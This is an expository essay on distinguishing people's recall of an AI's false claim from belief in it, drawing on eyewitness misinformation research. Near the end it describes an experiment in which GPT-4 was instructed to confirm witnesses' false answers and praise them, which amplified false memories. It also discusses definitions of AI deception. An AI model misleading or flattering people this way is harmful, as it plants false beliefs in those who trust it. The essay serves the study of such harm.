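# Distinguishing recall of what an AI said from belief in what it said

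## Recalling a claim, knowing its source and believing it

Researchers who study deception by AI systems often need to find out whether people who read or heard a false statement from a chatbot came to believe it. They usually rely on those people's answers to later questions. Someone who repeats the false statement may think it is true, or may only remember that the chatbot made it. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses and researchers who study advertising encountered this ambiguity long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

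In a hypothetical case, the residents of a town ask an AI assistant about their water supply, and it tells them that the tap water failed a safety test last year. The water actually passed. The next day, a researcher asks each resident to mark one statement true or false: "The town's tap water failed a safety test last year."

Recall is the ability to report that someone or something made a claim, whether or not one accepts it. Belief, which some researchers call endorsement, is taking the claim to be true. This is close to the standard philosophical sense, in which we believe whatever we "take to be the case or regard as true" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that a belief typically disposes a person to act as if the claim were true, so a reader who believes the assistant might start buying bottled water. Belief also comes in degrees,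 which many formal models represent as a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A true-or-false item doesn't distinguish a reader at 0.55 from a reader at 0.99.

Source memory is memory for where a claim came from, such as an AI, a person, an article or one's own observation. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with item memory, which is memory for whether one has met the item before. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) explains that people can recognize a statement as old from fairly little information but need more complete information to name its source. A reader may therefore know that somebody said the water failed but have no idea who.

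A reader may recall an AI's claim, believe it, do both or do neither. The table shows what a reader in each of these four positions might say if the researcher let them talk freely.

| Reader | Recalls the claim | Believes the claim | Answer in the reader's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | Yes | "The assistant told me it failed. I've been boiling my water since." |
| Owen | Yes | No | "The assistant said it failed, but I don't think that's right." |
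| Ines | No | Yes | "It failed last year. I couldn't tell you where I heard that." |
| Karl | No | No | "I don't know of any failed water test." |

Ines's position is fairly common. *Who Said What?* notes, in a discussion of witness memory, that people can know something without remembering the event they learned it from. Most adults could not say when they learned the capital of France.

Owen's position depends partly on when the researcher asks. Psychologists disagree about whether a person can understand a claim without at first accepting it. On the Cartesian view, a reader can accept a new claim, reject it or suspend judgment. On the Spinozan view, the reader accepts a claim automatically in understanding it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes attention and effort. If the Spinozan view is right, Owen believed the assistant for a moment and then stopped, and he might have ended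 up in Marta's position if something had distracted him while he was reading. On either view, a test the next day can only measure what he believes at that point.

### How people work out where a memory came from

The best-known account of how someone like Ines loses track of a source is the source-monitoring framework, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from. The framework's premise is that memories carry no stored label of origin. Ines's memory of the water claim isn't marked "assistant, Tuesday", so she has to infer the source to name it.

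Readers infer where a claim came from by using the details they remember with it. When a reader meets the claim, they also store some of its context: the look of the chat window, the time of day, a moment of alarm, whatever they were thinking. A distracted reader links fewer of these details to the claim. When a researcher asks about it a day later, the reader recalls some of the details, seldom all, and compares them with what memories from each possible source are usually like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so concludes that it was on the radio, not television. Memories of things seen tend to be rich in color and place, while memories of things imagined tend to hold more traces of the mental effort that produced them. But Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry on source monitoring, point out that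 some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

People usually make the comparison quickly and without noticing, which psychologists call heuristic judgment. Sometimes they make it slowly and deliberately, which psychologists call systematic judgment. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week and concludes that the memory must be wrong. People mostly use systematic judgment when a mistake would have consequences for them, and mistakes on a short online questionnaire rarely do.

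When people remember too few details to identify a source, they tend to guess one that fits the content. *Source memory for advertisements* describes people who decide they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the paper's politics. A reader who remembers only that the water failed may likewise settle on the local paper, since local papers report that sort of thing. Familiarity can also affect whether people judge a statement to be true. According to *Coping with high advertising exposure*, researchers often assume that people take the familiarity of a statement they recognize as a hint that it is true. This is one way a reader could end up like Ines, with the belief but not the recall.

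A source-monitoring error is a memory credited to the wrong source, and three kinds matter for claims made by an AI. In the first, the reader confuses two outside sources and says that the newspaper reported the failed test, when only the assistant did. In the second, the reader confuses being told with seeing, and remembers seeing the failing result in the laboratory's report. This is also a false memory, a memory of something that did not happen or happened differently. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a witness who remembers seeing the defendant with a knife but only heard about the knife later. In the third, the reader confuses an outside source with her own thinking, and believes she worked out from the taste of the water that it must have failed, when the assistant gave her the idea.

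All of these errors become more likely as the sources become more alike. Thierry, Spence and Memon (2001), in *Before Misinformation is Encountered*, cite an experiment in which four-year-olds mixed up what two similar women had said more often than older children and adults did. When the speakers were a man and a woman, the four-year-olds did as well as the older groups. An assistant's answer and a newspaper's website are both text on the same screen, so the framework predicts that readers will confuse the two more easily than they would confuse either with something a neighbor told them in person.

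Remembering where a claim came from doesn't determine whether a reader believes it. Owen might misremember the claim as coming from the newspaper and still reject it, and Marta could believe or reject it while knowing that it came from an AI. Nash, Wheeler and Hope (2015), in *On the persuadability of memory*, draw a related distinction between believing that an event happened and remembering it, in the sense of mentally reliving it. Persuasion often produces only the belief. Experimenters have also talked people out of believing in an event while much of the recollection remained. Nash and colleagues also report the criticism that many earlier researchers claimed to have created false memories when their measures arguably captured only false beliefs.

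Recall and belief can strengthen each other. In a model by Mazzoni and Kirsch that Nash and colleagues discuss, people who are convinced that an event happened to them become less strict about which mental images they accept as memories of it. By the same logic, a reader who is sure the water failed could later come to "remember" the laboratory's report.

### What a single true-or-false answer can show

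In most experiments on false claims, the researcher exposes one group of participants to the claim, waits, and then tests them. A control group that never encountered the claim takes the same test. The delay may be a few minutes or much longer; Zindulka and colleagues waited about a week before asking people which ideas they had produced with a chatbot. In eyewitness experiments, people who received false information after an event answer questions about it less accurately than people who did not, a difference psychologists call the misinformation effect.

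The study needs a control group because some people would mark the water item "true" whatever the assistant had told them. They may distrust the water company, remember a real failure in the next town, or guess. Ines could be one of them. She doesn't remember the assistant's claim, and her answer doesn't show whether she got the belief from the assistant or already held it. If a quarter of the control group marks the item "true", the researcher should expect that about a quarter of the exposed group would have marked it "true" without the assistant's claim.

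All four readers in the exposed group can answer "true", for different reasons. Marta believes the claim. Ines does too, though she has forgotten that it came from the assistant. Karl has no idea and may guess. Owen's answer depends on how he interprets the question. The item is worded as a belief question, which asks whether a claim about the world is true. But Owen read a passage yesterday and is answering questions about its topic today, as he would have at school. He may therefore treat the item as an attribution question, which asks what a named source said, and mark "true" because the passage said so. An answer of "false" is not much more informative, since it could come from Owen thinking about the world or from Karl guessing.

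Comparison with the control group accounts for Karl's guess and for any belief Ines already had, but not for Owen's answer, which merely reports what the assistant said. Control participants never read the claim, so they cannot repeat it. Answers of "true" that only report the assistant's words therefore occur only in the exposed group, where they look the same as answers from people who were deceived.

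### Answers that suit the researcher

Owen may also have a social reason to mark "true". Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants try to work out what a study is for and then try to help it succeed. They use cues that Orne called demand characteristics, which include rumors about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Some of the evidence was informal. When Orne's team asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they typically asked why, while similar people who had just agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked where they should do them.

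The tap-water study contains many such cues. Someone who reads an AI's answer about a town's water and is then asked about that water can guess that the researcher wants to know whether the answer influenced them. Orne thought that people respond to such cues largely without awareness, so participants who give the response the researcher seems to want need not be lying. Asking them afterwards whether they guessed the study's purpose only partly solves the problem, because they know that a "yes" may spoil their data and the researcher would rather hear "no". Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

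The pressure can also have the opposite effect. Orne suspected that when a study's purpose becomes too obvious, participants try so hard to be honest that they overcorrect. Once Marta realizes that the study is about gullibility, she might mark "false" to avoid looking foolish.

Later evidence supports Orne on the direction of the effect but is less clear on its size. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied what participants were told about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved toward the hypothesis by a small amount, 0.21 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and a new one should fall between 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found no effect in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand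 Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They recruited 2,254 people and told some of them the hypothesis before a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Those participants revised their view of what the researchers expected but behaved no differently.

That is reassuring for online research in general, but probably less so for studies of false claims. People already have moral views and some degree of generosity before they join an experiment, but few have an opinion about last year's water test, so the only answer they know may be the one the study gave them. It is hard to know how large this problem is in any particular study of AI claims without measuring it.

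### Why deception requires a belief

The difference between Marta and Owen matters because "deceive" is what philosophers call a success verb, meaning that an attempt to deceive someone counts as deception only if it leaves them with a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday, tells Paul so, and Paul believes her. Some philosophers say that Steffi has deceived Paul by mistake, while many others say that she has only misled him. Both groups assume that Paul ended up with a false belief.

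Writers on AI tend to define deception by the belief it produces, without requiring intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) restates Park and colleagues' influential definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a chain in which a system's signal leads the receiver to a belief, the belief leads to an action, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. They distinguish hallucination from deception because a system that merely makes something up gains nothing from the reader's response. The assistant's claim about the water might well be a hallucination, in which case it would not be deception on their account. Either way, Marta is boiling water that was safe to drink all along. A deception-harm estimate, the share of people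 an AI output has led to a false belief beyond the share in the control group, should count her if the output convinced her.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Ward and colleagues offer a stricter test of belief, based on behavior and designed for artificial agents. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently had it observed the claim to be false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its behavior does not reveal what it believes. Applied to people, the test rules out Owen's quiz answer as evidence of belief if he would mark "true" whatever he thought of the water, because he takes the item to be about the passage. Whether he drinks from the tap is better evidence, unless he would buy bottled water anyway.

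Some measures of AI deception don't test human readers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a formal model in which the simulated listener is naive by design and treats each fact it hears as true with a fixed, high probability. This is a reasonable way to score what a system says, because it shows what a trusting listener would come to believe, but it cannot show how many readers are trusting. Finding that out requires a test on people that distinguishes those who believe a claim from those who only recall it.

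## Eyewitness slide experiments: reporting, believing and remembering a suggestion

Eyewitness research has the longest run of experiments on people who repeat a false suggestion. In the standard design, participants watch an event, read an account or answer questions containing a false detail, and then take a test on what they saw. The false detail makes their answers less accurate, which is called the misinformation effect. Hardly anyone doubts this effect, but psychologists have argued for more than forty years over why participants give the wrong answers. A participant who picks the false detail may remember seeing it, may believe it because she read it, or may think the researcher wants her to pick it.

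### A stop sign and a yield sign

By 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus had found that a question can suggest a false detail without stating it. After showing participants a film, she asked some of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on a country road. The film showed no barn, but questions like this made people more likely to report later that they had seen one. The question presupposes a barn, and someone busy estimating a speed has little reason to check whether there was one. Researchers have since had an AI interviewer ask witnesses similar misleading questions.

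The suggestion and the final test in that study were both verbal, which may have helped participants retrieve the words they had read instead of the scene they had watched. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) therefore tested people with pictures. In the experiment, 195 students saw 30 color slides in which a red Datsun turns right at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. Everyone then answered 20 questions. Question 17 asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign, and 100 of the students got a version that named the wrong sign.

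After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students took a recognition test in which they saw pairs of slides and chose the one they remembered from each pair. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign. Guessing would have given 50%.

Part of that gap comes from the accurate question, which reminded students of the correct sign. A second experiment added a group whose question was neutral, mentioning only an intersection. Of the 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after the accurate question, 19 after the neutral one and 13 after the misleading one.

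Loftus and colleagues concluded that people integrate the suggestion into their memory of the event. On this view, someone who saw a stop sign and then read about a yield sign remembers an accident with a yield sign. But a participant might instead remember the stop sign and choose the yield sign to oblige the researchers. To check for this, the researchers ended the second experiment by explaining its purpose and asking people which sign they thought they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide (12%) then said that they had seen one sign and read about the other.

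This is some evidence against deliberate play-acting, but it comes from very few people. Someone who had played along had reasons not to admit it, as Orne's "pact of ignorance" would predict, and she had also just committed herself to the yield sign. The check also could not identify a participant who never noticed the sign and believed the questionnaire, because she would sincerely report a yield sign both times.

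To estimate how many people had noticed the sign, Loftus and colleagues showed the slides to another 90 people and asked them straight afterwards to fill in a diagram of the scene. Overall, 45% drew or named the correct sign. When the diagram included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to that spot, the figure was 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. The researchers took this to mean that at least half of their participants had stored the sign, which leaves up to half who may not have.

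A larger experiment, with 648 students, varied the timing. Among students tested at least 20 minutes after the slides, those who read the misleading question right after the slides were correct 46% of the time, and those who read it just before the test were correct 31.5% of the time. The second group was more confident when wrong than when right. The researchers suggested that a weak memory is easier to alter, but students whose questionnaire named no sign scored at chance after two days, so by then they probably had little memory left to alter. One would equally expect high confidence in a wrong answer from a student who remembers seeing the yield sign and from a student who has just read about one and trusts what she read.

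### Wrong answers without any loss of memory

According to Loftus and Hoffman (1989), the idea that a suggestion could alter a memory bothered people because textbooks of the time taught that stored memories are permanent and that forgetting is a failure to reach them. In *Misleading postevent information and memory for events* (1985), Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected on different grounds, arguing that misled people would do worse on the usual test even if the suggestion had left every memory of the event intact.

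Their slides showed a man who puts a calculator under a tool in his toolbox. If the tool was a hammer, the narrative that participants read afterwards called it a screwdriver in the misled condition and just a tool in the control condition. The usual test then offers a choice between the hammer and the screwdriver.

McCloskey and Zaragoza used a hypothetical case in which 70% of control answers are correct. That would happen if 40 of every 100 participants remembered the hammer and the other 60 guessed, half of them correctly. If the same 100 people were given the misleading narrative, 30 of the 60 who don't remember the hammer might choose the screwdriver because they remember reading about it. The other 30 would guess, 15 of them correctly, and the score would drop to 55%.

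The score can drop further without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose that 20 of the 40 people who remember the hammer also remember reading about the screwdriver. If half of these 20 choose the screwdriver, because they trust the narrative more than what they saw or want to please the researcher, the score is 45%.

| Correct answers per 100 participants | Control | Misled: some fill a gap | Misled: some fill a gap, some defer |
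|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the hammer and choose it | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Don't remember it and guess correctly | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 45 |

Real results can look much like this. In the last of their experiments, Loftus and colleagues used new slides, with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and had participants read a description that sometimes replaced the skis with a shovel. Participants were right 70.8% of the time without the false detail and 55.3% of the time with it. The researchers had said that the description came from someone who had spent much more time looking at the slides, so it was quite reasonable to believe it over one's own three-second glimpse.

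McCloskey and Zaragoza were testing whether suggestions damage memory, so for their purpose it did not matter why a person with an undamaged memory chose the screwdriver. Anyone measuring deception needs to know the reason, because people who believe the suggestion and people who do not can give the same answer on the usual test. People who never took in the tool and believed the narrative have acquired a false belief, as have people who remember a hammer but decide they must be mistaken. But a person who remembers a hammer, still thinks it was a hammer and marks "screwdriver" to be helpful has not been deceived.

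To find out whether the suggestion had impaired memory, McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the screwdriver from the test. Participants now chose between the hammer and a wrench, which neither the slides nor the narrative had included. People who remember the hammer should choose it, and everyone else has to guess, whichever narrative they read. In the hypothetical case, both conditions would score 70%. If the suggestion had erased or blocked some memories of the hammer, more of the misled participants would have to guess, so they would score lower than the controls.

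Across six experiments, misled participants were correct 37% of the time on the usual test, compared with 72% in the control condition. On the modified test, they were correct 72% of the time, compared with 75% in the control condition. From this, McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information does not impair memory for the event.

Their result is compatible with many participants having believed the suggestion. A participant who is convinced that the man hid the calculator under a screwdriver cannot report this on the modified test, which offers only the hammer and the wrench. She picks one, and half the time the researcher records a correct answer.

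### Could the modified test detect a small loss?

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the new test was not sensitive enough. With only two options, a person who has lost the memory still has an even chance of answering correctly. If a suggestion erased the memory of the hammer for 6 of every 100 participants, 3 of the 6 would guess correctly and the score would fall by only 3 points, which is the gap McCloskey and Zaragoza found. A gap that small could also be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for either side.

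Loftus and colleagues proposed a betting form as a better measure. The participant divides 100 points among, for example, four tools. Someone who is fairly sure about the hammer might give it 70 points and each of the others 10, while someone who is guessing would give each tool 25. The reply describes an undergraduate thesis in which William Benzing repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with this form. He found that misled participants did worse even when the suggested tool was not an option.

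However, the deficit was much smaller than on the usual test. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the usual misinformation effect may therefore come from people who never stored the original detail and favor the suggested one, but they denied that such people account for all of it.

Loftus and colleagues also pointed to answers that match neither the event nor the suggestion. In a 1977 study by Loftus, participants saw a green car drive past an accident, and some of them later read that it was blue. When asked to pick the car's color from a wheel of 30 strips, those who had read "blue" tended to choose blue or a bluish green. Someone who chooses bluish green isn't simply repeating the text. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that a person who remembers both colors might deliberately choose one in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people held to their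 blended answers so firmly, but they conceded that a blended answer doesn't quite prove that the stored memory has changed.

An experiment by Weinberg and colleagues led to a similar disagreement. Participants saw a yellow yield sign, and some then read about a stop sign. The test offered a yellow yield sign and a red one, but no stop sign, and misled participants still did worse. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that anyone who remembered reading about a stop sign would be drawn to the red yield sign because it looks more like one. Loftus and colleagues saw this resemblance as the test's advantage, because it let people show a memory that mixed the two signs.

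Later experiments partly supported each side. *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) reviewed them. Several had found a deficit on the modified test when the critical object was conspicuous and participants waited three to seven days before the test. Researchers had generally found no deficit when the object was at the edge of the picture and the delay was under half an hour. In one experiment of this second kind, misled participants chose the right object as often as the controls but took longer, so the suggestion apparently interfered in some way.

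Loftus and colleagues ended their reply by questioning whether anyone could ever settle what happens to the stored trace, because an untouched memory of the hammer might always survive but be inaccessible. They thought researchers would do better to study what people "honestly claim to recall". The usual test cannot identify honest recall, because a participant who honestly recalls a screwdriver gets the same score as one who knows she read about it.

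### Asking where the detail came from

A source test can distinguish these two participants. It requires participants to say where they encountered the screwdriver, with the narrative as one of the possible answers. In the usual recognition test, they only choose whether the hammer or the screwdriver was in the slides.

In 1989 Zaragoza and Koshmider compared the usual test with a source test in *Misled subjects may know more than their performance implies*. On the usual test they found the familiar effect, with 53% correct in the misled condition and 77% in the control condition. On the source test, participants could answer "saw" for an item they remembered seeing in the slides, "read" for one they remembered from the narrative, or "consistent" for one that fitted what they knew of the event.

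| Answers about the suggested item | Control | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| "Saw" | 15% | 15% |
| "Read" | 21% | 59% |
| Any other answer | 64% | 26% |

The share of "saw" answers was 15% in both conditions. It should have been higher after the misleading narrative if the suggestion had given people a false memory of seeing the screwdriver. Control participants had neither seen nor read about a screwdriver, so their 15% is the rate of this mistake without any suggestion. The narrative did raise the share of "read" answers by 38 percentage points. Those answers were correct, so many participants could say where the screwdriver came from when the question invited them to.

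The test doesn't show that the misled participants recognized the suggestion as false, because "read" is a true answer about where the screwdriver came from whether or not a person accepts what she read. Marta, who boils her water because the assistant told her about a failed test, would choose "read" if a researcher asked where she got the idea. Owen, who thinks the assistant was wrong, would choose it too.

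The "consistent" answers can't show how many participants believed the suggestion, because each participant could give only one answer per item. Someone who had read about the screwdriver and also thought that the man used one could truthfully give either answer, but choosing "read" ruled out "consistent". When "read" answers rose by 38 points, the other answers together had to fall by 38 points, even if nobody's opinion about the tool had changed. A researcher who counted only the participants who answered "consistent" as believers would miss those who believed the suggestion but answered "read" because they remembered the narrative.

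The table below lists five participants who saw a hammer and read about a screwdriver, and the answers each would most likely give.

| What the participant remembers and thinks | Hammer or screwdriver? | Hammer or wrench? | Where did the screwdriver come from? | Believes it was a screwdriver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers seeing a screwdriver | Screwdriver | Guesses | "Saw" | Yes |
| Never noticed the tool, trusts the narrative | Screwdriver | Guesses | "Read" | Yes |
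| Remembers a hammer, trusts the narrative more | Screwdriver | Hammer | "Read" | Yes |
| Remembers a hammer, wants to please the researcher | Screwdriver | Hammer | "Read" | No |
| Remembers a hammer, rejects the narrative | Hammer | Hammer | "Read" | No |

Three of the five have a false belief. The usual test would count four people as misled, and the source test would count one. The modified test would not distinguish the third participant, who is deceived, from the fifth, who is not. Even together, the three tests would not separate the third participant from the fourth, because those two give identical answers on all of them and differ only in what they think about the tool.

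### Remembering an event and believing that it happened

Psychologists could treat these differences as a side issue because their dispute was about memory. Someone who remembers seeing a screwdriver re-experiences some of the scene, such as the color of the handle or its place in the toolbox. A person can believe that the tool was a screwdriver without any such experience, just as jurors reach firm beliefs about crimes that none of them saw. Belief without memory of the event is much more common than the memory without belief that Nash and colleagues described, and it is the usual result of reading something and trusting it.

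The difference affects how easily a lawyer can expose the mistake in court. If a lawyer asks how she knows about the screwdriver, a witness who believes in it because she read about it will say so, while one who misremembers seeing it will sincerely answer that she saw it. An estimate of harm from deception has to include both, because counting only people who misremember seeing the false detail would leave out those who believe it while knowing it came from a text.

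### People who do come to remember the suggestion

Zaragoza and Koshmider's result left open the possibility that suggestions sometimes produce false memories of seeing. In *Misleading suggestions can impair eyewitnesses' ability to remember event details* (1990), Stephen Lindsay separated the effects of memory from those of trust and the wish to please. Before the test, Lindsay told participants that the later narrative contained no correct answer to any of the questions. Participants who remembered that the screwdriver came from the narrative then had every reason to leave it out, especially if they trusted the researcher or wanted to help. Those who still reported it had probably lost track of where it came from.

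Lindsay also varied how hard it was to tell the slides and the narrative apart in memory. In the harder condition, participants received the narrative shortly after the slides, in similar surroundings, and took the test two days later. In the easier condition, they received it two days after the slides, in different circumstances and just before the test. Only participants in the harder condition often reported suggested details as things they had seen. The source-monitoring framework predicts such errors when people encounter two sources in similar contexts.

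Participants in both conditions also had more trouble recalling the true details that the narrative had contradicted. In the easier condition, they could exclude the suggested screwdriver but were still less able to recall the hammer they had seen. This is evidence against McCloskey and Zaragoza's claim that suggestions do not affect memory for the event.

Four years later Zaragoza, whose own work had cast doubt on false memories of seeing, published evidence for them. In the five experiments in *Source misattributions and the suggestibility of eyewitness memory*, Zaragoza and Lane gave people misleading information about an event and then tested whether they remembered where it came from. Some participants came to think they remembered seeing things they had only read about. This happened more often when the false detail was part of a question than when it was part of a narrative. To answer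 a question about an event, a person has to recall it, and she may then picture the suggested object in the scene. Her memory of the suggestion will then contain visual detail, much like a memory of something she saw.

Belli and colleagues showed 77 high school students slides containing four critical objects and gave them a narrative that was wrong about two of them. The test instructions made it very clear that the narrative had included misleading suggestions. For each object, students then answered one question about what the slides had shown and another about what the narrative had said, and they could leave either blank. Students could therefore report both versions instead of choosing between their own memory and the narrative.

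The students had 154 opportunities to report a suggested detail and did so 103 times. In 33 of those cases (32%), they gave it as something they had seen in the slides. Some of these answers would have occurred without the narrative, because students gave the same wrong details in answer to 6% of the slide questions about control objects. The figure was 21% for objects that the narrative had misdescribed, so the suggestion added about 15 percentage points.

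In 28 of the 33 errors, the student correctly wrote that the detail was in the story but wrongly added that it was also in the slides, so these students had not forgotten the narrative. A source test that allows only "saw" or "read" would force them to leave out one of the two sources, and those who chose "read" would appear to have no false memory.

In 62 other cases the student named the suggested detail as part of the story and left the question about the slides blank. These students remembered reading about, say, a wrench and did not claim to have seen one. We can't tell from these answers whether they thought the man had used a wrench. They had a reason to doubt it because they had been warned that the text contained some errors, but they hadn't been told which details were wrong.

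The same researchers also looked for damage to the original memory, and had to account for guessing. In their first experiment, 72 students recalled 47% of the slide details for control objects and 37% for objects that the narrative had misdescribed. But people who can't remember a soft drink or a tool tend to guess "Coke" or "hammer", and they guess more when they have no suggested answer to write down. The researchers gave the same test to people whose slides had left out the critical objects, and their guesses would have been scored as correct more often in the control condition (7.8%) than in the misled condition (2.8%). Guessing could therefore have produced a good part of the difference.

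A later experiment with 288 undergraduates dealt with this by leaving some objects out of the slides and measuring how often people guessed them. Guessing rates no longer differed between conditions. Participants who had seen an object still recalled it less often if the narrative had contradicted it, even though the instructions invited them to write down both versions. The key comparison was statistically significant across objects but fell slightly short of significance across participants. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people do lose some access to the original memory, though the loss is modest.

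### How the source question changes the error rate

The share of people who misremember seeing something also depends on how a researcher asks, as Dodson and Johnson showed in *Rate of false source attributions depends on how questions are asked* (1993). Their participants looked at photographs of some scenes and read descriptions of others. The researchers then asked some participants only whether they had seen a picture of a given scene, yes or no. They asked others where they had come across the scene and listed the possible sources, including the written descriptions. People who answered yes or no claimed more often to have seen pictures of scenes they had only read about.

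The participants had the same experiences to draw on, so the difference must have arisen when they took the test. A yes-or-no question about a picture lets people use a heuristic and answer "yes" because the scene seems familiar. A list that includes "I read about it" reminds them that the scene could be familiar for another reason, so they judge more systematically, looking for details that would show whether they saw the scene or read about it.

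In a pilot study before their main experiments, Loftus and colleagues showed 129 people the stop sign and the yield sign at different points in the test and asked each time whether it was a slide they had seen. Misled participants said yes to the true slide 71% of the time and to the false one 70% of the time. Most people said yes to whichever sign came up first, apparently because the two slides were so alike, so the similar rates may not reflect a complete loss of memory. The researchers then switched to showing the slides in pairs.

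A figure such as 15% or 32% therefore depends on the test as well as the people who took it. Zaragoza and Koshmider asked directly about sources and found no increase in false memories of seeing the suggested details. A yes-or-no question might have produced an increase in the same participants. Asking about sources probably better measures what people can work out when they try, while a yes-or-no question better measures what they would say in conversation, where nobody reads them a list of possible sources. Neither question measures whether the person thinks the claim is true. In Dodson and Johnson's experiment, the scenes participants read about were not false accounts of the scenes they saw, so there was nothing for them to be deceived about.

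### What the dispute settled

The misinformation effect itself held up throughout. A preprint, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, combines 1,998 results from 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. On average, misleading information lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations. That is about three and a half times the average shift of 0.21 from telling participants a study's hypothesis, although the two figures come from very different tasks.

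The results varied so much between studies that the effect may be several related phenomena, as the preprint suggests. Warnings given after the misinformation reduced the effect. A warning can persuade people to stop relying on a text or to check their sources more carefully, but it cannot restore an erased memory, so at least part of the usual effect must come from how people use the memories they have.

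In the preprint, the effect was larger in studies where the control condition was more accurate. This is hard to explain if people only fill gaps, because participants who remember the event well have fewer gaps to fill. The pattern could reflect real interference with memory. It could also be an artifact, since control scores near the bottom of the scale leave misled scores little room to fall.

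The two sides never fully agreed on what happens to the original memory. Lindsay's experiment and those of Belli and colleagues make it hard to argue that suggestions never interfere with it, but they can't show whether the suggestion erases the old detail or only makes it harder to retrieve. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, July 2026), which Loftus co-authored, reports an online version of the traffic-sign experiment. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read about the wrong sign reported the correct one less often than controls.

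In another experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order of the original and misleading events. If people report the suggestion just because it is more active in memory, the order should matter little. But the effect disappeared on a two-option test. The researchers think this favors the idea that later information blocks or overwrites earlier information, but they warn that reversing the order may have affected the result in other ways.

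The evidence on false memories of seeing falls between the early claims. Some people come to remember seeing what they only read, and this happens more often when the sources are similar or when a question makes people picture the scene. These people are a minority of those who choose the suggested item on the usual test. Many of the others can say where the suggestion came from as soon as someone asks.

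The experiments never measured well how many people believe the suggestion. The betting form probably comes closest, because it records how sure a person is. Wiechert and colleagues used one with four options to see whether participants were only reporting strategically. The misinformation effect was smaller than on the two-option test but did not go away, and they concluded that the wish to give the expected answer explains only part of the effect. The bets still don't show why a participant is sure. A participant who has forgotten the sign and trusts the other witness will bet on the wrong sign, and so will one who remembers seeing the wrong sign.

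## Chatbots that misinform witnesses and readers

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, replaced the misleading questionnaire of the eyewitness experiments with a chatbot. They showed people a video of a robbery, then had a language model interview them about it, with false details in some of the questions. Earlier researchers had studied deepfakes, and one group had found that a social robot misled people about as much as a human did, but the team considered conversation with a language model unexplored.

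People interviewed by the chatbot later gave more than three times as many false answers as people who had only watched the video. Chan and colleagues call these answers false memories. Some probably are, but a witness who remembers seeing a false detail gets the same score on their test as one who only believes or repeats it.

### An AI police interviewer

The researchers recruited 200 people online and told them the study was about what happens when people view video of a crime. Everyone watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a shop. They could not pause the footage, and afterwards they played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 50.

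The control group had no interview. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery on an online form. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted program that the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. The last group also answered these questions from what was introduced as an AI police chatbot, but GPT-4 replied to each answer.

Five of the 25 questions were misleading, like Loftus's question about the barn. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The others introduced false details about a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. In an interview for The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus said that hiding a falsehood in a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

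GPT-4's replies pushed participants further toward the false answers. The researchers instructed the model to treat false answers to misleading questions as correct and to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence". When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when set up to mislead, but doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people.

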